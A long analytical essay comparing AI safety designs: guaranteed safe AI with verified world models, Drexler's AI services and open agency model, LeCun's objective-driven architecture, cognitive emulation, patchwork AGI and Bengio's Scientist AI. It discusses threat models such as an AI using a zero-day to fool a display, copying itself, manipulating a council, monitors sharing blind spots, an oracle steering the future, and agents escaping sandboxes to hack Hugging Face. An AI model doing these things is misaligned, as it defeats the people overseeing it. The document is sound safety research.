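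The critic's example came from an earlier question about Dalrymple's plan. Someone wants a screen that reliably shows which program is running on their computer. An AI submits a program that uses a zero-day (a software flaw the defenders don't yet know about) to change what the screen shows. To prevent this, the world model has to distinguish the malicious program from a harmless one. A model that can't tell them apart can only be safe by blocking both, and then nobody can run any code. The critic argued that telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

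Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper, replied that the plan does not require people to build the model by hand, and that the model does not have to predict as well as the AI. It has to predict only the variables that matter for the specification, and only for the kinds of output the AI may produce.

The critic doubted that this saved much work, since almost anything can affect a safety variable through a chain of causes. It would be like building a text predictor for only the lower-case text of scientific papers, which would be about as hard as building one for all text.

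Skalse answered with existing examples of useful proofs based on small models. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users. Engineers show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Similarly, a fairly simple world model might be enough to prove that an AI never copies itself to another computer, never communicates outside an approved channel or never tampers with a particular sensor.

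The critic accepted that such checks improve safety but pointed out that people can often do them with existing tools. The framework adds something only if a newly built world model can handle important cases that existing tools can't. The critic thought a readable model with the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would not be enough. The world model would have to be smarter or have a very different set of abilities.

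Skalse argued that a safety model should be "narrow but deep", unlike GPT-3, which knew a little about many things. With a detailed model of the human body, for instance, people might prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. They could then check the work of an AI that designs medicines, even if the AI knows many things that the model leaves out.

The critic has the stronger argument about the zero-day as long as the AI may submit any program to an ordinary computer. The defenders can avoid the problem by changing the task. One way is to verify that the computer has no flaws of this kind, though the person who first raised the example wondered whether verified computers would cost much more than ordinary ones. Another is to limit what the AI can submit. The water company's AI sends numbers for valves and pumps, and a number between 0 and 100 can't introduce a program unless the software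 that reads it is faulty. This second approach depends heavily on Skalse's condition about the range of outputs, which excludes some of the most valuable uses of AI, such as writing software that will run on other people's machines.

The human body is a better example for Skalse because a model of it would allow a useful check that today's tools can't perform, which is what the critic asked for. It also shows that a model can omit nearly all of the world and still be useful. But Skalse concedes that no such model exists, and that nobody could currently run large-scale inference on it if it did. The critic's point about intermediate causes also applies inside the body, where a chemical may be harmless until the liver converts it into something else or the patient takes a second medicine. Trained networks have produced much of the recent progress on proteins, so a model of the body would probably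 also be largely learned. Its guarantee would then rest on statistics about its past accuracy rather than on an expert's audit.

### Trusting a learned world model

The critic also objected that if engineers train a world model by the usual methods and can't read it, it's unclear why it should provide any guarantee, or how they could find the part of it that represents harm. The critic compared this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it has worked out internally. The critic thought Dalrymple and colleagues would have a sound plan if people had access to all the important internal variables of a predictor that was as good as the AI at predicting those variables, and could define harm in terms of them. In the critic's view, nearly all the difficulty lay in getting that access.

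Skalse agreed that training a black box on raw sensory data and then trying to interpret it was unpromising. Engineers could instead train a network to predict the relevant variables directly. A network for the water company would output the chlorine level at each tap, so nobody would need to search its internals for a representation of chlorine. The engineers would have to be able to measure the variables during training, and to use the network only in situations similar enough to its training data for statistical guarantees to apply. They would also have to assume that the world model isn't itself trying to deceive them.

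Skalse uses chess to explain why a world model could be useful even if people can't read it. Suppose developers want to be sure that no opponent can beat their chess AI within a certain number of moves. They could have people look for ways to beat it and retrain it on those games, but the next opponent may find a new way to win. Alternatively, they could train a second network to predict what the rules allow, measure how often it is wrong, and then prove that the AI can't lose within that number of moves according to the learned rules. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, so the second network can be accurate even if it would play badly. If a real game ever contradicted the second network's predictions, the developers could stop the AI.

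This is the best reply to the claim that judging takes as much intelligence as acting, because an environment can be far simpler than the best way of behaving in it. But an exhaustive proof grows quickly with the number of moves it covers. A chess position typically allows about 30 moves. The AI's policy fixes its own moves, so a proof covering five opponent moves has to consider about 30^5, or 24 million, lines of play. Ten moves would require about 590 trillion, unless the verifier finds shortcuts. If the learned rules were wrong in one position in a million, evenly spread errors would affect about 24 of the final positions in the five-move proof. Skalse grants that the AI might steer towards such errors, and claims only that the guarantee would be much stronger than one from human testers.

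Skalse also expects that developers will in practice have to allow some unreadable components to stay competitive, at least in some fields. This is a substantial concession to the bitter lesson from someone who helped write the framework. It still leaves room for readable programs in the many tasks where people can explain their reasoning. Skalse would count a large collection of rules of thumb as readable if people could understand each rule, even if nobody knew why it worked.

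### Proofs about machines in the physical world

Critics concerned with engineering practice have raised a more basic difficulty, which is that a proof is about symbols, and someone has to establish that the symbols match the machine. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that the design would behave correctly for every permitted input, but their proof did not cover the atmosphere, the terrain or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to faulty programming. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

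Biology is much harder to model than a landing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a DNA synthesis machine could require proof, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Modelling also requires data on the starting state. When Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, and at that rate a whole brain would take a million times as much.

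These figures are a strong argument against simulating people atom by atom, but toxicologists and structural engineers use simplified models and leave a margin for error. Sceptics reply that such models yield estimates, and that nobody should call an estimate a guarantee. This objection is stronger against Tegmark and Omohundro, who promise that certain things will never happen, than against the 2024 framework, which can state a limit that includes the model's error. For a machine that might print a pandemic virus, though, even a fairly small remaining probability of harm could be unacceptable.

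Omohundro has answered that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design new ones with verification in mind. He also argues that the fundamental physics of everyday life is already known, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. The known physics supports his argument less than he suggests. To predict the behaviour of a pump or a liver from quantum theory, scientists use approximations that they choose partly by experiment, and each approximation can make a proof about the model fail to apply to the real system. Omohundro is more convincing about his main targets, which are secure software, cryptography and chips that don't leak secrets. People make these things to a specification, so the model can match the object much more closely than in biology.

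Even for software, protecting the world from a program is harder than protecting the program itself. A programmer can prove that code never overruns its memory. It is much harder to prove that the code never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's database, because the programmer would need a model of every system the code might contact, including its flaws, which is the zero-day problem again on a larger scale.

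Defenders hope AI will do much of this work. AI has become far better at finding proofs since 2024, but the sceptics expected that. They see the bottleneck in the earlier steps of building the model and measuring the world. Better reasoning may well produce better models, but it can't supply missing measurements.

A valid proof also has to describe the machine actually in use. Buyers of a DNA synthesiser could check every line of its certificate and still not know whether the factory had followed the design or someone had added a back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet know even less, because they can't see which program is answering them. A regulator would therefore have to inspect hardware and software repeatedly, and developers would have to give the inspectors access. This weakens the hope that rivals could rely on certificates without trusting each other.

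Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, addressed the most common criticisms in 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The reply defends the framework's specific use of formal methods, not every attempt to apply them to AI safety. This separates it from more sweeping promises about provable safety and seems the right position to defend. In the discussion of the reply, one commenter also rejected the charge that the whole agenda was vaporware, noting that the paper setting out the framework was less than a year old, that nobody had promised large projects for 2024, and that ARIA, a British research agency, was among those funding work to test the ideas. This was a reasonable answer at the time, but it gets weaker with each year that passes without a working example outside a narrow field.

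### Whether the model must include people

Worden accepts that a world model could make a neural network safe to use, because a guardrail that can veto any output lets people reason about the whole system without understanding the network. But most descriptions of world models focus on physical objects, and an AI's mistakes often cause harm through people. A self-driving taxi, for example, has to deal with passengers, pedestrians and saboteurs as well as the laws of motion. Worden therefore argues that the model must also represent the social and mental worlds, including what the AI and its user both take for granted in a conversation.

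Worden also argues that engineers must build the model from explicit symbols or conventional software, because a neural network inside the guardrail would bring back the problem the guardrail was meant to solve. If Worden is right about both requirements, the framework needs a handwritten model of minds, the part of the world that people have been worst at writing down. Sutton's warning against built-in knowledge is most persuasive on this subject.

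Skalse, who defends the framework, says a useful world model might have to cover human behaviour, but that it would be better to avoid modelling it. Leaving it out looks feasible for many industrial tasks, because the specification can concern pressures, doses and temperatures, but it is not feasible for an AI that talks to people about whatever they like. Dalrymple, posting as davidad, concedes that a general-purpose chatbot beyond a certain level of capability could not be safe unless developers first solved the much harder problem of giving it good values. He thinks AI could still transform the economy without such a chatbot, if people used AI's abilities only through a process in which they first agreed on specifications.

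Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher, was not reassured, because a malicious superintelligence that can't talk to anyone directly might still manipulate people through the things it designs for them. He expects more protection than that from something called "guaranteed safe". The water company can leave persuasion out of its world model as long as the AI only sends numbers to the pumps. But if the AI also writes the analysis that convinces the city council to raise the chlorine limit, it can change the specification itself, and a proof about the pumps doesn't protect against that.

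## AI services and modular agents in place of one general agent

A city could use one AI service to compute valve settings for its water supply and another to write reports for the council, with neither having a goal that covers the whole supply. This would make it harder for the AI controlling the water to talk the council into raising the chlorine limit. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get everything they want from advanced AI through services like these, and would then have little reason to build one general agent.

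### Drexler's case for services

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, begins by describing AI research and development as a collection of tasks, such as designing a network, training it and testing the result. As AI improves, people can automate more human tasks, including these. Progress could then speed up enormously without any system rewriting itself, because one set of stable programs would build and test the next.

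Rohin Shah, who summarised the report, stresses that a service has limits on its resources and running time as well as on its task. Drexler's main example is a translation service. It could have extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, because that knowledge improves translations, but its task would end once it produced the translated text. Contrary to a common worry, Drexler expects stronger optimisation to make an AI less dangerous when its task is bounded, because training for quality and economy removes computation that doesn't help with the task, including any that could be used to plan for world domination.

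This depends heavily on the bound. Drexler also imagines an AI with full internet access that is trained to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid.

The services are comprehensive because one of them develops new services. If no existing service can design a desalination plant, the development service could train a new system or combine several old ones, so the collection would be as general as any agent. Drexler concludes that a general agent would add "no compelling value", because people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every ability. A general agent would have to contain all the same abilities, and the means of developing new ones, in one system where nobody could test them separately. Drexler's conclusion follows only if abilities gain little from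 being in the same system, and his critics doubt that.

### Structure between learned components

Drexler assumes that developers will train many services end to end, so nobody has to write down what a service knows, and that the resulting networks may stay unreadable. People impose structure from outside the networks by deciding what information each one receives, what it keeps from one job to the next, and which other systems check its output. For example, without knowing how a service works inside, they could restore it to a saved copy after every job so that it can't build up a plan over many jobs.

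He also expects separate components to perform better. A network that learns about people only from driving may rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, while one that has learned about playgrounds has often seen children chase balls. A car that can consult a general model of human behaviour should be safer than one that learned everything on the road. Sutton would have no reason to reject this argument, because it favours reusing learned knowledge.

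The bitter lesson therefore counts less against Drexler's structure than against the handmade features that lost in computer vision. Speech recognition is a less favorable precedent for his structure, because Hearsay's communicating modules lost to Harpy's single model.

His safety claims are more modest than those made for guaranteed safe AI. He sees no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build a general agent unless others prevent it. Services could also help criminals, or begin to act together like an agent that nobody designed. He hopes people will have very capable services for security and oversight by the time a dangerous agent appears.

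### Would someone assemble the services into an agent?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, questioned whether AI services would arrive well before dangerous general agents. He argued that anyone with access to the services could connect one that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both an internet connection. If that is easy, dangerous agents will arrive at almost the same time as the services that are supposed to contain them. Drexler expected a delay because he thought general agents needed conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services could grow out of ordinary engineering.

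Shah tried to defend the delay by arguing that existing methods trained systems to optimise over limited periods, and that it was unclear how to produce one that planned for the very long term. He said that connecting a planner that thinks for an hour to an executor that performs the next step would not create long-term aims in either. Dai replied that a bounded planner asked to cure cancer could still produce a plan that involved deceiving people or even killing them all. Shah accepted this but still thought the danger would be easier to handle in a written plan, where people could look for it, than hidden inside an agent. He admitted that he could not fully explain why.

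Shah's distinction is useful as long as someone reads the plan. Dai imagined a hurried builder who would remove whatever made the plan readable and have one machine write plans for another. McCluskey, a reviewer of Drexler's report, worried about the same pressure in medicine. Drexler wants people to divide the search for a cancer cure into narrower tasks and check each one, which might delay the cure by hours or by months. McCluskey had not found a realistic case where the delay would give people a strong reason to use an agent instead, but he thought this one was close enough to be unsettling.

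The demand for agents may also come from people who don't care about the wider economy. When Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, one reader objected that services meet the needs of the productive economy but not those of an individual who just wants more money and would pay a lot for an agent that earns it without supervision. The same reader expected a single agent to react faster in a conflict. Another replied that armies would reject a weapon that modifies itself, because it would no longer be the product they had tested. This is a good argument against self-modification, but the objection was about speed and keeping the whole situation in view, neither of which requires an agent to modify itself.

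### Would one general system make separate services obsolete?

Some researchers expect to find a single learning algorithm that can master any task. One participant in the 2019 debate thought this would not matter much for safety, since generality and goals are different properties. Developers could put the general algorithm inside every service and still have a translator that only translates. Shah mostly agreed, but pointed out that services would no longer come before agents. If services had not already captured the economic benefits of AI, someone would have much more to gain from building an agent.

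Shah disagreed with Drexler mainly about integration. He argued that an opaque, unified system would eventually beat a transparent collection of services on any given task, which is the claim behind the crossover model. Drexler replied that nobody could train a system end to end on everything. He asked what its inputs and outputs would be, and what score could measure its improvement at conversation, driving and AI research all at once. He also thought that subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, so one network would gain little from learning them all. Where connections matter, services could exchange the kind of internal vectors that pass between the layers of a network, or their developers could train them together.

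Shah answered that closer integration would make the services harder to understand. If two services communicate in vectors that people can't read, nobody can tell what information either one has, and Drexler's controls stop working. Another reader suggested an experiment on the sparse connections. Researchers could join the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, train both, and see whether the links between them become strong.

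Language models have since provided part of the answer to Drexler's question. They take in and produce text, and a single pretraining loss covers every subject. Training on that loss was enough to give one model useful ability in chemistry, Greek and programming. This doesn't show that learning Greek helps with chemistry, but developers no longer need it to, since one large network is often more convenient than a hundred small ones. The loss still doesn't cover everything people want from a model, so developers add further training for particular kinds of work.

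In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson defends Drexler by comparing Drexler's critics to Marx and Engels, who expected a few giant firms to absorb the whole economy. Economists find that firms do better to make something in-house than to buy it when the work needs close coordination or contracts are hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Hanson thinks people regularly overestimate how easy it is to build huge firms and huge unstructured programs, and that Drexler's critics make the same mistake.

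The comparison with firms is helpful but limited in an important way, because a firm can't copy its best chemist into every department, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a general model at once. This removes much of the reason to train specialists, but the copies still need separate tasks, and somebody still has to decide what each one may do.

### Drexler's revision after language models

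In 2023 Drexler accepted much of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many of them. He thought general agents now looked easier to build than they had in 2019, and that people would probably build them even though services made them less valuable. He wrote that language models also "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that an agent must be more complicated than a set of services, because they fit so many abilities into one system.

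He kept the main claim. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, which he described as generality making specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent was more valuable or safer than an equally capable organisation of AI systems. He also took some comfort from the fact that language models learn a great deal about the world from text, so developers may not need to let an AI learn by acting freely in a realistic environment, which he considered more hazardous.

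The 2019 report's controls included limits on what a service knows, such as restricted information and a narrow course of training. These limits are much less effective when the service is a copy of a general model, which already knows nearly everything its developer could give it. The safety argument therefore depends more on controls over tasks, tools and memory, which still work. For example, a program that only lets a model return a translated paragraph prevents it from attacking a computer network, even if it knows how, unless the program has a flaw or the person reading the paragraph acts on it.

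### The open agency model

Drexler built his later design, described in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), on those remaining controls. He observes that a language model can produce many answers to one request and that people throw most of them away. He proposes organising important work in the same way. To build a factory, for example, people would state the goal and a budget, and several generative models would propose plans. Other models would criticise and compare the plans. After people chose one, separate systems would carry it out in small steps, while monitors compared the results with the plan and called for changes when necessary.

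The designers fix the roles and the relationships between them, but everything inside a role can be learned. Drexler stresses that one large, capable model could fill any or all of the roles. The capability argument therefore has little force against this design, because the organisation can use a better model as a planner or a critic as soon as it comes out. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures*, Drexler adds that developers find it hard to make a public chatbot behave well in every possible situation, but would find this easier with a model that has one role, specified inputs and a limited set of actions.

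The relocation argument challenges the use of critics in this design, because they have to find the flaws in a plan written by a model as capable as they are. Drexler relies on diversity among the critics to make this work. Suppose each critic misses a given flaw 30% of the time. If five critics err independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Suppose instead that all five are copies of one model, and that 5% of flaws are of a kind this model never notices. Then at least 5% of flaws will get through, however many copies the designers add.

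Readers of the proposal worried more about competition. One doubted that an organisation with so many human decisions could react in time to a hostile AI, or be cheap enough for ordinary work. A defender replied that AI could do most of the evaluating too, and guessed that the arrangement would need perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware. The defender thought companies would pay for this wherever a single disastrous action could bankrupt them. That may be right for designing a drug or a factory, which takes months anyway. But automating the evaluation replaces the human judgement that made the arrangement reassuring with a model of what people would approve of.

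Drexler does not recommend the model for everything. He thinks single agents are efficient and unproblematic for narrow, fast tasks such as driving.

### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Yann LeCun wants to build an agent from separate modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them. The remaining two are a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task. LeCun (2023) calls the approach objective-driven AI, because the agent plans by searching for the actions that best meet its objectives.

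In simplified form, the actor looks for the actions a_0, …, a_(T−1) that minimise

c(s_1) + … + c(s_T) + v(s_T), where s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t and f is the learned world model. The function c is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and training can't change. It can include guardrails, which are penalties for breaking fixed rules of behaviour. The function v is a learned critic that estimates the costs after step T. The agent performs only the first action, then observes the world again and makes a new plan.

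LeCun wants the world model to leave out irrelevant details. A driver needs to know what nearby cars will do, but not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move. He therefore trains the model to turn a stretch of video into an abstract description, and to predict the description of the next stretch instead of its pixels. An agent with a stack of such models could plan at several levels, first deciding to mix the batter for a crêpe and then working out how to move its hand.

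Nearly all of this is learned, and gradients can pass through every module, so developers could train the modules together. Much of the capability argument therefore doesn't apply to the design. The relocation argument is more damaging, because the fixed guardrails work only through learned predictions. For example, a household robot might have an intrinsic cost of 1 point for every second it takes and 100 points for hitting a person. A shortcut past a child saves 20 seconds, or 20 points, and the world model predicts a 10% chance of a collision. The expected penalty is 10 points, so the robot takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points makes the expected penalty 100, and the robot goes around. But if the world model mistakenly puts the chance at 1%, the expected penalty is 10 points again and the robot takes the shortcut.

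The engineers also have to define a person for the cost module. They can wire the module to a battery gauge or a force sensor, but no sensor measures whether someone has come to harm. Harm would have to be calculated from the agent's learned description of the world, which may change as the agent learns, while the cost formula stays the same. According to *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the design could lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem with the intrinsic cost. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that minimising these costs is mathematically the same as maximising rewards in reinforcement learning. LeCun's guardrails therefore share the difficulty of writing a reward that an agent can't satisfy in some unwanted way. His design does let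 an engineer check which predicted outcome led the agent to choose an action, provided that joint training doesn't make the actor and the world model hard to tell apart.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue this approach at his own company, AMI Labs, which is developing world models that let agents plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has raised $1.03 billion, and that research from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found current world models still brittle. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as a bet against the rest of the industry, since LeCun thinks language models will never reach real intelligence. According to *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company does not expect to sell a product for around five years. That timeline makes the competition argument a serious problem for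 LeCun's design, even if the design turns out to be both safer and more capable.

LeCun does not seem worried about what other developers might build in the meantime. At a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks from agents (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). Forlini asked him about an incident that July, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). LeCun said the agents had done what people asked of them, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a program). If he is right, the incident supports putting limits outside the model, but it also shows that a leading developer can get those limits badly wrong.

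### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed a more restrictive design in February 2023. Its engineers would build a system from many small calls to language models, arranged so that a person could follow the system's reasoning step by step. They would collect and reuse arrangements that work reliably, much as programmers rely on the well-tested features of a programming language. The steps and the connections between them would be fixed, and only the model inside each step would be learned.

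The company also wanted to set a fixed limit on what the system could do. Its defenders hoped to avoid the problems of controlling an AI far more capable than people, rather than solve them, by never reaching dangerous abilities unexpectedly. Engineers would build a proposed system only if they could predict how it would behave. They could then improve the design through trial and error, which is much riskier when one error might be a catastrophe.

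The capability argument is strongest here, because accepting the ceiling means giving up the gains that Sutton describes. One sympathetic critic doubted that the approach could handle hard problems by itself. A defender can reply that the ceiling is the purpose, and that much valuable work doesn't require more than human reasoning done quickly and cheaply. But that reply holds only if every other developer accepts a similar ceiling. The small steps also give less protection than they appear to, because the language model inside each step is as opaque as any other, and people can check its reasoning only to the extent that the text it writes reflects how it reached the answer.

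### The 2019 forecasts and the many-agents hypothesis

Drexler's forecasts were about half right. He was wrong about specialised components, as general language models now do translation, his main example, along with many other tasks. He was also wrong that general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs. Developers made them by connecting a language model to tools and running it in a loop, which is very close to what Dai described. But AI is automating AI research piece by piece, as Drexler predicted, and agents do much of their work by calling tools and other agents. In OpenAI's protein experiments, a general model used specialised models for part of the job.

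In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this patchwork AGI and cite Drexler's services as a precedent. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report, even if no single agent could. One agent takes the request and sends a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first puts the results together.

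The economic argument for modular agents is that the best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised one may still cost a little less. Common protocols let agents find each other and exchange work, and as connecting them gets easier, the network could become more capable very quickly. The cost argument is plausible for routine work but weaker for the hardest tasks, where a buyer may gladly pay for the best model. A cheap specialist is also often a smaller general model with extra training.

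If the hypothesis is correct, Drexler was right that general ability can come from many bounded parts, but this would not make the result safe. Structured design helps because people choose the parts and how they connect, whereas nobody chooses the whole of a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice when a patchwork becomes generally intelligent, because there would be no single system to test. A better program for assigning tasks could suddenly cause this change. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay closely connected.

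They propose several layers of protection, including rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The layers work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. That may be hard to achieve, because many agents could be copies of the same model. The authors count this as an advantage, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But if the monitors are copies too, they may overlook the same things as the agents they watch.

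The market rules would also keep agents in a controlled environment, away from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with people checking their output before it affects the outside world. A company could do this with agents it runs itself. It would be much harder with a patchwork that forms by accident, because the agents would belong to many owners, who had connected them to the internet for their work.

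## Scientist AI and the choice to build a predictor without goals

A developer who uses copies of one model as both agents and monitors has to trust that model in both roles. Bengio wants to train the monitor differently, so that it has no goals that a false report could serve. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he now leads, is developing this design, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2025 proposal with precise training conditions and a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous system.

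They argue that ordinary training gives a model goals nobody specified. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate people, including their wish to stay alive. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers people like, which encourages flattery, and for reaching goals, which encourages it to seek things useful for almost any goal, such as more resources. A weather model, by contrast, can forecast a storm without any preference about whether it arrives. Bengio thinks a general AI could forecast the behavior of people and other AIs in the same way, even when they lie or scheme.

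### Separating facts from claims

Developers would begin with the same text they use for ordinary language models and mark every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven theorem. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records only who said what, where and when. Developers would therefore record the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared only as something the Society wrote in 2025. In an interview that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio said engineers could classify whole sources at once instead of judging each sentence.

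A neural network called the Predictor then learns from these records. Given a statement y and some context x, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the set of n records. P_0 is the prior, the probability of each explanation before considering the records, which is higher for simpler explanations. The posterior is what a reasoner with unlimited computation would conclude from the prior and the records. It can still be wrong if the records are misleading or too few.

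Suppose the manager of the water company says that the main pump is sound. A model that imitates text learns that managers say such things, whereas the Predictor has to estimate whether the pump is sound. If 90% of such pumps are sound, and managers call a pump sound 95% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.93

The manager's word has raised the probability that the pump is sound by only three percentage points. If a sensor then records a vibration that occurs in 5% of sound pumps and 50% of faulty ones, that probability falls to 59%.

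A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes possible causes as sentences, such as "the pump is sound" or "the manager is afraid of being dismissed", so nobody has to list them in advance. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several sets of explanations. When a record contains someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. The network therefore has to estimate what is true even in subjects such as psychology and politics, where the data contain few established facts. People can then ask it about those subjects in the factual form.

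Bengio and colleagues assume, but don't claim to have proved, that the factual form will keep its meaning there. Their main reason is that facts explain more than claims do. One fact about a chemical can account for what hundreds of authors wrote about it, while a theory that includes only who said what has to account for each author separately. They suggest testing the assumption with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about what is true or what someone would say.

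The Predictor is a learned world model, fairly close to the second level on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio co-wrote. Scientist AI differs more from that paper's design in its safety specification. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called it "essentially impossible" to define harm by a formula when people and society are involved. In Scientist AI, people describe the harm in ordinary language. If the description has several plausible readings, the Predictor should spread its probability over them, and the system can refuse when it is uncertain. This removes the need for a formal definition, but almost any description of harm to people has several readings, so it brings back Dalrymple's worry about a safe AI that does nothing.

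### A guardrail that compares answering with silence

The Predictor only outputs probabilities. The scaffold decides what to do with them. Before releasing an answer q, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of a harmful event H in two cases, one where it releases q and one where it withholds it. It then calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | withhold q)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. People choose both H and α. The logarithm gives weight to small risks. A rise from one in a million to ten in a million has the same Δ, about 2.3, as a rise from 1% to 9%, because both multiply the odds of harm by ten.

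LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, and the scaffold would return a symbol meaning that it makes no prediction.

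This comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice. That is often true for a question about toxins, but not for a controller that goes silent while a reservoir overflows. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. Small risks can also accumulate. If the increases added up, 100 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 would together multiply the odds by about 22,000. The safety argument must therefore also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk of all its answers below a limit.

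### What consequence-invariant training forbids

The central rule is that training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, expected or desired effects of people using its answers. The rule forbids reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and training on users' approval. It also forbids developers from choosing between two saved versions based on which made better predictions after release.

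That last practice is risky because a system that gains from being right about the future may also gain from making the future easier to predict. Bengio gives the extreme example of an oracle that misleads people into giving it more computing power, or into killing each other, since a world without people would be easier to predict. LawZero gives a milder example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly. Consequence-invariant training rewards only a good fit to records that existed before the training run began, which the Predictor's outputs cannot change.

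The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on this ability. Publishing a forecast can make it true. If publishing an 80% chance of victory would give a candidate an 80% chance, and publishing 20% would give them a 20% chance, either forecast would be accurate. The scaffold has to choose between them using a rule that people have written and audited, so that the choice doesn't depend on a hidden preference in the network.

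Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, for every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. In their example, a number moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences each step. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. But it could steer the number to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

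The paper acknowledges this gap and adds that the protection depends on how many such symmetries real events have, which it does not analyse. It is hard to say what the equally likely mirror image of an AI copying itself to another computer would be. The plain rule about training signals seems more useful in practice than the mathematical version, and exactly how the two relate is still an open question.

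The plain rule also applies to one training run at a time. Later observations, including the effects of earlier predictions, may enter the data for the next run. If a company kept the training recipe that had produced the best-selling predictions, it would be selecting for consequences across generations of the Predictor, even if every run obeyed the rule.

### The theorem and its two factors

A real network trained to match the posterior will fall short of it. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if running it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers.

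They sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among networks with random, untrained weights. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

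The bound holds within each band because the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before training, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

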